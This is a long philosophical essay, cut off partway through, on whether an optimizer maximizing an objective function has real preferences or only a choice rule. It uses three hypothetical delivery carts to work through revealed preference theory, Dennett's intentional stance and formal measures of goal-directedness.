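# Whether an optimizer with an objective function has preferences or only a choice rule

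## Objective functions, choice rules and two meanings of preference

An objective function is a rule that gives each option or outcome a number, where a higher number means better by that rule. A route planner can score routes by travel time, and a chess program can score positions by the chance of winning. Engineers, economists and AI researchers describe many systems as maximizing such a function, meaning that the system takes the available option with the highest number. People who choose the option they rate highest usually say that they prefer it. People disagree about whether a system that maximizes a function also has preferences or has only a rule for choosing, like a coin sorter's rule for dropping coins into slots.

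Knowing that a system maximizes some function U does not settle whether it has preferences or only a choice rule, because "maximizes U" can mean two things. It can mean that the system's outputs are the ones that score highest under U, or that the system chooses its outputs by computing U for each option and comparing the results. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an ideal rational agent by its outputs. Such an agent does whatever its evidence and built-in knowledge suggest will maximize a performance measure set by outside observers. The goals need not appear anywhere inside the agent. One of the chapter's examples is a calculator's square-root function, which succeeds if the square of the displayed number equals the number the user typed. The calculator can meet that standard with a short program or a long table of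 roots, and few people would say that it prefers right answers to wrong ones.

The argmax of an objective function is the option with the highest number, or all such options if there is a tie. An optimizer is a system whose outputs maximize, or nearly maximize, some objective function. Machine-learning engineers also use "optimizer" in a different sense, for the algorithm that adjusts a network during training. A choice rule maps each set of available options, or menu, to the option taken, regardless of what produces the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a slightly more general version, the "choice function", which can return several options from one menu. A choice function must meet two formal conditions, neither of which involves scores, reasons or minds. It must return only options from the menu, and it must return at least one if the menu is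 not empty.

An objective function U and a way of breaking ties together define a choice rule, which selects from any menu M the option x with the highest U(x). A choice rule can be converted back into an objective function only if its choices satisfy certain consistency conditions.

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, a reward function scores each step, and training uses those scores to change the system. Lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020) give an example in which every step has a reward of −0.04 and the run ends with a reward of plus or minus 1. The slides describe a reward function as indicating what is good "in an immediate sense", which here means good by the designer's rule. A policy is the trained system's mapping from situations to actions. It is therefore a choice rule that depends on the situation as well as the menu, and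 its definition doesn't include any notion of good or bad.

### Three delivery carts

Suppose a depot has three delivery routes and scores each by parcels delivered minus twice the minutes taken.

| Route | Parcels | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Route A delivers the most parcels and route C is the quickest, but route B wins because the score subtracts two parcels for every minute. If it subtracted half a parcel per minute, A would win with 8 points to B's 7.

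The table cart stores a list of menus with one route beside each. Three routes make seven possible menus, so the list has seven lines. The cart's maker calculated the scores on paper and stored only the winning routes in the cart. This design does not scale, since ten routes would need 1,023 lines, and Russell and Norvig put the table for a chess-playing agent at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. They also object that a table-driven agent would be lost if its environment changed unexpectedly. But they grant that such an agent does implement the mapping its designer wanted, and the table works well for three routes.

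The scoring cart instead stores the formula and a way to predict parcels and minutes. When it receives a menu of routes, it predicts both for each route, computes the scores and picks the route with the highest score.

The trained cart runs on a neural network. During training it tried routes and received the score as a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusted the network to make high-scoring routes more likely. Now that training is over, the cart receives no reward. It takes in a menu and puts out a route. Nobody wrote the formula into the network. Training may have produced something in it that works like the formula, or something closer to a memorized list, and we cannot tell which from the cart's choices from these menus.

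All three carts choose B whenever B is on the menu, and choose C from {A, C}. They share one choice rule, and each is an optimizer for the delivery score, but they arrive at their choices in different ways.

| Cart | Stores the score formula | Predicts parcels and minutes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table cart | No | No | No |
| Scoring cart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained cart | Not by design, but may have learned an equivalent | May have learned to | Yes |

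Anyone who thinks one cart prefers B and another merely outputs B has to point to a difference in this table or some other difference in how the carts work.

### Ordering and evaluation

The dispute is partly about what "preference" means. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four concepts of preference in ordinary English. A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it to be better. "Racial preferences" in university admissions favour some applicants, without implying that the admissions staff like them more or think them superior. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which one to bring. The delivery score "prefers" quick routes in the admissions sense, because the rule gives them an advantage whether or not anyone judges them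 better.

The argument about optimizers mainly concerns two senses of preference. Preference as choice ordering is a ranking derived from what a system chooses or would choose. Preference as comparative evaluation is a state of the system in which one option counts as better than another.

An observer can work out the carts' choice ordering without opening any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives a simple method, its simplest, in which X ranks at least as high as Y if the system takes X from some menu that also contains Y. X ranks strictly higher if the system also never takes Y when X is available. The carts take B from the full menu and never take A or C when B is available, so B comes first. They take C from {A, C} and never take A when C is available, so C comes second. The ordering is B, C, A for every cart.

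Comparative evaluation requires more. The same entry treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, where "subjective" means that the evaluation belongs to some agent. "B is better than C by the delivery score" is a fact about two routes and a formula, and it would be true even if every cart were dismantled. The claim that the cart prefers B to C is about the cart, so it needs some further fact to support it, and people disagree about which fact that is.

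Hausman also separates partial evaluations, which rank options by one criterion, from total evaluations, which take in everything the agent considers relevant. When partial evaluations conflict, the agent has to weigh them against each other. The routes rank A, B, C by parcels alone and C, B, A by minutes alone. Neither ranking puts B first, so someone had to decide how many parcels a minute is worth, and for all three carts the maker decided. It is unclear how much this counts against the carts having preferences, since people do not pick most of their own tastes either. But very little of the weighing happens inside a cart, and in the scoring cart it is just a multiplication and a subtraction.

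Either kind of preference can exist without the other. Someone can prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another although nobody gets to choose between the two outcomes. An agent can also select an option without preferring it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) defines a hard choice as one in which the agent has no preference. Such an agent can still pick an option by flipping a coin or applying a "scalarised" reward function, which combines several objectives into one number, but the choice stays as hard as before. The delivery score is a scalarised function. The paper counts a hard choice as resolved only if a preference emerges from deliberation in which the agent itself changes. That would be an odd requirement for an ordinary preference, such as liking tea better than coffee. But the weaker point, that picking an option by its score does not amount to preferring it, does apply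 to the carts.

The term "utility function" adds to the confusion. In decision theory, preferences come first and the utility function represents them. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the values of AI systems, follows this convention, so U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. For the carts, 3, 2 and 1 would represent the ordering B, C, A as well as 4, 3 and 2 do. In this sense, "the cart has a utility function" only restates that it has a choice ordering, so it cannot be evidence that the cart evaluates anything. The cart's maker, however, wrote the score first and then built something whose choices follow it. "It maximizes U" is true in both cases, which is one reason people who agree on that sentence can disagree about whether the cart has preferences.

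Some philosophers would rule the carts out at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a mentalist view on which preferences are states of mind. Mentalists of this kind place machines alongside plants and institutions, as things that lack such states even when their behaviour fits an ordering. But this sorts things by kind without explaining what a machine would need in order to move to the other side, and it cannot tell one cart from another. Five more specific answers are available:

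- Consistent choice: a system prefers B to C if its choices fit a ranking that puts B above C. All three carts pass.
- Predictive ascription: a system has preferences if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance.
- Adaptive disposition: the system's behaviour must go on serving the same objective when circumstances change, for example by dropping route B when roadworks make it slow.
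- Inner evaluation: the system must contain a state that stands for how good an option is, and its choice must depend on that state.
- Something at stake: the outcome must matter to the system itself. Nothing in the description of the carts suggests that it does.

### Preferring and desiring

A preference involves a comparison between at least two things, which a desire doesn't require. Nora can want tea without having any alternative in mind, and a patient can prefer one dental treatment to another while wanting neither.

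Much of the relevant philosophy and much of the writing on AI is nevertheless about desire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that people can ascribe desires, beliefs and knowledge to such models under fairly undemanding conditions, but urges more caution about consciousness.

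Arguments about desire also apply to preference when the theory behind them explains what makes one desire stronger than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual account, on which one desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, the agent would act on the first when it believes it can satisfy either but not both. An agent with a stronger desire in this sense already prefers one option to the other. Other theories measure strength by how much pleasure the agent would take in getting what it wants, or by how good that thing seems to it, and each gives its own account of preference.

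On the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Critics object that a woman with a stutter would then count as desiring to stutter. The same objection can be made to the claim that the table cart prefers B, since its output of B may be closer to a tic than to a judgement about routes.

Other arguments do not transfer from one meaning of preference to the other. Evidence that a system has several desires does not show that it prefers one thing to another unless something also ranks them. An argument that a system has no desires does not show that it lacks a choice ordering, because a system can have a choice ordering without desires.

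Whether desires or preferences are more basic is also unsettled. In *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), Schulz asks whether conative states, the ones that move an agent to act, are fundamentally single desires or comparisons. Schulz argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency decides the question, but that comparisons make some observed patterns in decision making easier to explain. If comparisons are more basic, a theory of desire that omits them leaves out the fundamental conative state. If desires are more basic, preferring B to C means wanting B more than C, and the literature on desire applies almost directly to comparative evaluation.

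## The view that preferring is choosing consistently

The least demanding of the five answers comes from economics. On this view, to prefer tea to coffee is to take tea when both are on offer and to make other choices consistent with that. Economists call this revealed preference theory, and it began as an attempt to remove psychology from the study of what consumers buy.

In the 1930s economists explained purchases by preferences and utility, which many of them thought nobody could measure. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried instead to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). He aimed to do this by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala 2019, *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*).

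### The weak axiom

Economists now call Samuelson's main restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a chooser takes x from some menu that also contains y, it never takes y from a menu that also contains x. (This version assumes no ties. If a menu can yield several options, the axiom becomes: when x is among those taken from one menu containing y, and y is among those taken from another menu containing x, x must be among those taken from that other menu too.)

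A shopper's menu is everything they can afford at the day's prices, and not every possible menu occurs. A shopper can therefore satisfy the weak axiom even though their choices form a cycle of three or more baskets, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out these cycles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

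Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Amartya Sen in 1971 showed that, if the chooser's choice from every menu is known, the choices obey the weak axiom exactly when some complete, transitive ordering puts the chosen option at the top of each menu. A complete ordering compares any two options. A transitive ordering ranks x at least as high as z whenever it ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z.

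The proof is short when there are no ties. An option x ranks above y if the chooser takes x from {x, y}. Every pair is a menu, so this ranks every pair. If x ranks above y and y above z, a chooser offered all three must take x. It cannot take y, because it took x from {x, y}, and it cannot take z, because it took y from {y, z}. Since it takes x with z available, it cannot take z from {x, z}, so x ranks above z. The same reasoning shows that whatever the chooser takes from a larger menu ranks above everything else on it.

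The three delivery carts face four menus with more than one route.

| Menu | Route taken | What the weak axiom then rules out |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | B | Taking A when B is available |
| {A, C} | C | Taking A when C is available |
| {B, C} | B | Taking C when B is available |
| {A, B, C} | B | Taking A or C when B is available |

The carts never do anything listed in the last column, so the ordering B, C, A fits all their choices. There are 24 ways to fill in the middle column (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and only six obey the axiom, one for each ordering of three routes. With four routes, only 24 of 20,736 would. A table cart whose list was filled in at random would therefore probably violate the axiom.

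But a cart that maximizes a fixed score cannot fail. Suppose that each route has one number, which stays the same whatever else is on the menu, and that no two numbers are equal. If the cart takes x when y is available, x has the higher number, so y is never the highest-scoring route on a menu that contains x. It makes no difference what the numbers measure. A cart that ranked routes alphabetically would pass, and so would one that used numbers its maker once drew from a hat. (With ties, the maker needs a fixed way of breaking them, since a cart that flipped a coin between B and C would sometimes take one and sometimes the other.)

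If preferring is choosing consistently, all three carts prefer B to C. Having a preference also no longer differs from having only a choice rule, at least for consistent choosers, because the choice rule and the ordering contain the same information.

### Why defenders accept the result

Defenders of the view don't take this as proof that it is wrong, though many people would. The most combative defenders are the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in their case: only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory; two theories that imply the same choices have the same content; and economists should build theories that represent choices, ideally as maximizing some objective function. If the second claim is right, "the cart prefers B" and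 "the cart has a rule that yields B" are the same theory in different words.

Newer defences of this view are milder. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, treats talk of preferences in economic models as convenient shorthand for hypotheses about what agents choose in given external circumstances. As Beck points out, an economist who thinks this can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. She uses the word in a technical sense at work. In that sense, we can say that the carts prefer B without implying that they have minds. But even if economists have good reason to use "preference" for a pattern of choices, it does not follow that there is nothing more to preferring.

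According to Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the technical use helps economists mainly by widening the range of choices their theory covers. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that leaves open how choices come about can apply to all of these. The carts are an unusually clear example, because a depot manager needs only the ordering to predict which route a cart will take from these menus.

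Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory poorly match the ones people cite to explain what they do. Suppose Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", the two choices conflict. To make them consistent, a theorist has to describe each option in more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, and whether this is the last tea bag. Thoma may well like the taste of coffee and want steady nerves, but it is much less plausible that she also has an attitude to drinking coffee on a morning with no meeting and plenty of tea left. Yet the ranking that obeys the axioms is a ranking of these detailed options. Thoma concludes that it is better understood as a summary of choices, from which we can try to infer the simpler attitudes behind them.

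If preferring B is just taking B, then "the cart took B because it prefers B" seems only to repeat the choice it is meant to explain. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by unification, bringing many facts under one pattern. A ranking of ten routes, for example, replaces the long list that a table cart would need. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, comparing an account of behaviour to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though mapmakers draw it from the terrain alone.

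### Choices made on false information

Hausman and others object that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but thinks Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent has the opposite preference, so he goes to Bella Napoli too.

The same thing can happen to delivery carts. Suppose one scoring cart has an outdated map, so it predicts 2.75 minutes for route B, which really takes 2. A second scoring cart has a correct map, but its maker set the charge at four parcels per minute instead of two.

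| Cart | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated map, two parcels per minute | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Correct map, four parcels per minute | −6 | 0 | 1 |

Both carts rank the routes C, B, A, make the same choice from every menu, and obey the weak axiom. But if someone corrects the first cart's map, B's score rises to 4 and the cart switches to B, although its formula hasn't changed. An observer who identifies preferences with choices among routes has to say that the cart's preferences changed. It seems more natural to say that the cart had been using the wrong travel time for B.

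Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts part of this. Thoma argues that economists should describe options to fit what the agent believes about them, and can still treat preference as choice among options described that way. On this view, the cart with the outdated map chose "5 parcels in 1 minute" over "8 parcels in 2.75 minutes". That doesn't conflict with its later choice of "8 parcels in 2 minutes", which is a different option. The cart with the higher charge turned that option down, so the two carts no longer have the same preferences.

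Guala thinks that this kind of repair gives up the original goal, because beliefs are among the things Samuelson's programme was meant to avoid. Economists also cannot easily recover beliefs from behaviour, since they would need to know the agent's preferences to do so. Beck also objects to Thoma's proposal to include a feature in the description of an option whenever the agent's believing in it affects what the agent chooses. The straightforward explanation for this effect is that the agent's preferences track that feature. If so, the theorist has used information about preferences after all.

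Beck's complaint is weaker when applied to machines, because an engineer can change one number in the cart's map, see which route results, and so learn which features matter without assuming anything about preferences. The circularity Guala describes is also easier to avoid when the predicted minutes are stored in a memory that people can read.

The repair creates a problem for the carts, though. Suppose the table cart's maker used the outdated map to work out the list, so the cart now takes C. The maker had the wrong travel time, but the cart stores no travel times, so nothing inside it could determine whether it prefers C or prefers B and is mistaken about the travel time. Describing options as the chooser takes them to be makes sense for the scoring cart but has no clear application to the table cart, so the repair brings back a difference between the carts that the theory was supposed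 to ignore.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Sen, who helped to prove the ordering result, also gave the best-known examples of sensible people who violate the axiom. A polite guest won't take the last apple in a bowl but would take the same apple if there were two, so adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between that apple and nothing. In another of Sen's examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but you might go home if the invitation were to tea or cocaine, because you would have learned something about your host from the extra option.

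A cart can behave like the polite guest. Suppose its maker adds a rule to leave the quickest available route free for ambulances and take the highest-scoring route that remains. From {A, B} the cart leaves B free and takes A. From {A, B, C} it leaves C free and takes B, although A is available, which violates the weak axiom. The cart is still maximizing something, since we can write a score that heavily penalizes the quickest route on each menu. But optimizers are guaranteed to satisfy the axiom only when their scores stay fixed from menu to menu.

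The usual reply is to redescribe the options. If "B when it is the quickest route" and "B when it isn't" count as two options, the ambulance cart is consistent. It ranks "B when it isn't the quickest route" first, "A when it isn't the quickest route" second, and any route that is the quickest last. Thoma treats the coffee and the tea in the same way.

However, the test rules nothing out if theorists may redescribe options without limit. They could count "B from {B, C}" and "B from {A, B, C}" as different options. No option would then appear on two menus, so all 24 ways of filling in the table cart's list would satisfy the axiom. Thoma's rule about perceived features doesn't obviously prevent this, because a cart receives the whole menu as its input.

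Vredenburgh's idea of unification suggests one way to decide when a system has preferences. Redescribing its choices as preferences is worthwhile when the description is shorter than the list of choices. This is true of the ambulance cart, especially with more routes, but not of a list that someone filled in at random. On this test, a system has preferences to the degree that its choices can be compressed, whereas the weak axiom is either satisfied or not.

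### Preferences as unobserved causes

Dietrich and List reject the whole approach. They hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons and electromagnetic fields, which people also cannot observe directly. Scientists accept unobserved things when their best explanations require them. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived, and their theories are about the people. In the same way, even if choices were the only evidence economists had, their theories could be about more than choices. The evidence in a science also tends to grow, and verbal reports and brain measurements are already available.

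Rubinstein and Salant (2008) separate mental preferences from choice, since someone can prefer one season to another without ever choosing between them. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal. A defender can appeal to what people would choose if they could, but this makes a preference a fact about the person that would show up in behaviour under certain conditions, rather than a record of behaviour.

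The argument from electrons gives different results for different carts. Economists often estimate a utility function from the menus they have observed and use it to predict choices from menus they haven't. Suppose that the depot adds a route D, with nine parcels and two minutes. An economist who assumed that each minute lowers utility by a fixed amount would predict that the carts take D over B, since D delivers one more parcel in the same time. The prediction is right for the scoring cart once D is on its map, and the stored formula explains why. The prediction fails for the table cart, which has no line for any menu that contains D, even though it was based on the same earlier choices. Attributing an inner ranking to the scoring cart therefore helps predict its choices from new menus, whereas the table cart's list already explains every choice it makes.

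Beck makes a similar point in reply to the revival of revealed preference theory. If we attribute a set of preferences to people as inner states, we claim that whatever produces their choices can produce all the choices those preferences imply. Suppose Thoma chooses coffee over tea except on mornings with meetings, and we watch only on mornings without them. "Always ranks coffee above tea" would summarize every choice we saw, but it would be false as a claim about what produces those choices.

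Beck also argues against treating choices as causes of other choices. Suppose someone steers the scoring cart down route C by hand when the menu is {B, C}. The next time all three routes are available, the cart will take B as usual. The earlier movement doesn't influence the later one, because both normally depend on the mechanism inside. A defender can say instead that the circumstances cause the choice, as Vredenburgh has suggested. Beck grants that this sometimes works but thinks it misses useful evidence. Suppose Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony regrets that the fair won't happen and gives nothing only because he expects nobody else to give, while Vince hates fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to expect that he would contribute if his neighbours did, which is hard to explain if preferences are only patterns of choice.

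Beck replies to Thoma that functionalism has that range too. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what plays that role, so they can also ignore the details of how a choice comes about. They could take the role from economic theory instead of everyday talk about wanting coffee. The preference would then be the entire mechanism that leads someone to choose coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings.

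This is a good answer to the claim that economists have no alternative to revealed preference theory. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to deny that machines have preferences, because if a preference is whatever plays the right role in producing choices, the scoring cart's formula is a candidate. Thoma reads functionalists as ascribing preferences to any agent, including a pigeon, whose choices a decision-theoretic model robustly captures. Dietrich and List are more cautious. They treat the role as a sign of a mental state and allow that such states may have other characteristics, which only the subject can confirm. Excluding the scoring cart would require a richer account of the state, such as Hausman's view that preferences are total evaluations.

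### Positions between choice and mind

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) doubts that economists need an explicit definition of preferences, and regards Hausman's account as a useful model of the theory instead. If Angner is right, human evaluations can fit the theory, and a cart's choices may fit it too. Economists then do not have to settle whether the cart *really* prefers B, although people outside economics may still want to know.

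Guala calls preferences belief-dependent dispositions, which different things can produce in different cases. This rejects both of the standard options. Preferences are not behaviour, because the same preference leads to different behaviour when beliefs change, and they are not always mental, because economists attribute them to households, committees and animals. For example, after a bout of food poisoning, Tony turns down pepperoni pizza three times because of the same preference, which is produced first by a gut feeling, then by thinking about it and finally by habit. In a robot the cause is mechanical, and Guala recommends "engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

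On Guala's account, preferences don't have to be consistent. Three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates Smith–Jones–Brown, Brown–Smith–Jones and Jones–Brown–Smith. In pairwise votes, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two to one. No single ranking fits these results, but Guala still counts them as the committee's preferences and explains the cycle by the voting rule.

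Guala gives more weight to how behaviour responds to incentives. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a regular demand curve. Guala takes findings like these as evidence of preferences "in the genuine sense of the term". But Vince's cocaine habit falls outside the theory of choice if no change in price affects it. By this standard the table cart resembles the habit because it takes B however slow B becomes, while the scoring cart switches to C when B's predicted time passes two and a half minutes.

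## The view that preferences are ascribed because they predict behaviour

If we know that Nora likes window seats, we expect her to book early and to turn down an aisle seat, even if we have never seen her do either. On Dennett's account of belief and desire, a system has preferences if and only if ascribing them to it successfully predicts its behaviour in this way.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

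Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would trace the machine's electrical state forward using the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. From the design stance, she would assume that every part works as designed and follow the program step by step. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their programmers to do this. She can still take the intentional stance, assuming that the machine has information about the board and the goal of winning, and that it will make the most reasonable move given both. Then she looks for that move herself.

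Predictions of this kind are riskier than the others because they fail if the machine breaks down or if its program plays badly. They also often don't single out one move. But Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit, and that being able to ignore the rest is very useful.

In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical matter and did not claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires. In the 1981 paper he went further and claimed that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system that people can reliably predict by ascribing them.

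This claim needs some limit, because we can describe almost anything as an agent. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and its behaviour would always fit that description. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and invented a belief and a desire to match.

Dennett would grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he thinks they have very little content. The same device could control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it makes its states concern heat in particular. If engineers add a camera that recognizes shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and it becomes more natural to say that its states are about temperature. Dennett sees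 only differences of degree, with no point at which real beliefs begin.

The delivery carts are near the bottom of this scale. The table cart's list would work just as well in a machine that chose among three radio stations. The scoring cart's formula would work for any two quantities, if one counted in favour of an option and the other against it.

### Patterns that cheaper descriptions miss

If having preferences depends on how useful it is to ascribe them, then whether something has preferences may seem to depend on who is predicting its behaviour. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. The Martians would have no use for the intentional stance, which seems to imply that, from their point of view, people have no beliefs.

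Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers when the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. All of these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and the Martians cannot see that if they see only particles.

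In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses data compression to say what makes such a pattern real. Listing the dots in an image of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the image shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If the dots are scattered randomly, no description is shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found it.

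We can apply the same test to choices by replacing the list of dots with a list of menus and the option taken from each. With three routes, picking out one of the 24 possible lists takes about 4.6 bits, and picking out one of the six rankings takes about 2.6. But we must also state that the cart takes the highest-ranked route available, which would probably use up the two bits saved. With ten routes, the list takes about 2,290 bits and the ranking about 22, so a preference ordering is a very good description of a cart with ten routes but a doubtful one of a cart with three.

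Ascribing preferences can help predict a system's behaviour even when its physics is simple and completely known. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by one fixed rule, so anyone with enough patience can predict the whole grid exactly. Some enormous arrangements of cells can carry out any computation, including playing chess. To predict a chess-playing arrangement by the rule, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knows it is playing chess can instead look for White's best move. This prediction will usually be right, although the program may play badly or stray cells may disrupt it.

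### Ascribing beliefs to a program whose code we have

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, makes a similar case from within computer science. He holds that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. In his view, ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

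McCarthy gives six reasons to ascribe beliefs and goals to a program even when its full code is available and anyone can simulate it. We often cannot observe the program's current state directly, and a simulation may be a billion times too slow. No finite number of simulations establishes a general statement about what the program will do. A description in terms of beliefs and goals may also be easier to understand than the code, closer to what the designer had in mind, and the best way to state how two programs differ.

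Several of these reasons apply to the scoring cart with the outdated map. An engineer who sees it take C when B is available can guess that it has the wrong time for B and check the map without reading the rest of the program. The shortest way to distinguish it from the cart that subtracts four parcels per minute is to say that the first is mistaken about B and the second cares more about delay. These reasons mostly don't apply to the table cart, because it has no hidden state, simulating it means reading one line, and its list is already easy to understand.

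Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also define wanting by behaviour. In *Learning to Want*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has humanlike feelings. This behaviour includes anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. A chess program does some of this and the table cart does none of it, so wanting in their sense requires more than predictability.

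### Agents and devices

Dennett does not say how much better an intentional description has to predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the question into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, then compares two kinds of explanation.

The device model consists of rules that go directly from the system's situation to its action. Each rule gets a prior weight, and the model's probability for the observed actions, D, is the weighted average over all the rules. The agent model consists of goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions in that environment and assumes that the system takes a best action most of the time and makes an error otherwise. Averaging over goals and error rates gives a second probability, G. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

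P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The numbers below are negative logarithms of D and G, so the model with the lower number explains the movement better.

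| Movement | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon makes the agent model about 940 times as likely as the device model. Even the slow trip to the blue balloon is classed as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules. Both models fit random movement badly, but the device model is favoured at 92%.

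The results depend a good deal on which hypotheses the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent model scored 30.30 if goals could change along the way and 92.14 if they couldn't, against 64.49 for the device model, so allowing goals to change reversed the verdict. The observer also could not have inferred that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, because that wasn't one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

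To apply a simplified version of the calculation to the carts, suppose the device model spreads its probability evenly over the 24 possible lists and the agent model spreads it evenly over the six rankings, with no errors. After the cart has chosen once from each of the four menus, only one list and one ranking fit its choices. D is then 1/24 and G is 1/6, so the probability that the cart is an agent is 80%. With four routes, it would be 99.9%, because there are 20,736 lists and only 24 rankings.

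The table cart gets the same 80% as the others, even though it runs on a list. An observer who knew that makers usually derive their lists from a score would put nearly all of the device model's probability on the six orderly lists, and the 80% would fall to about 50%.

For the trained cart, the most relevant example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its policy network can play well without looking ahead, by reacting to the position on the board. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so Orseau and colleagues think that the network strongly invites the intentional stance. (On the causal definition discussed in *Discovering agents*, by contrast, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects.)

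### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system's MEG with respect to a utility function U is higher the better we can predict its decisions by supposing that it is optimizing U.

To make the prediction, we need to know how a system that optimizes U would behave, including one that does so imperfectly. For each average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. MEG then compares the best of these model policies with a uniform guess:

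MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and q ranges over the model policies. D ranges over the system's decisions, Pa_D is whatever directly influences each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

For a single choice, the model policies have a simple form:

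q(x) = exp(β·U(x)) / Σ_y exp(β·U(y))

β determines how strongly the choice follows U. At zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the choice concentrates on the option with the highest utility. When β is negative, options with lower utility are more likely to be chosen.

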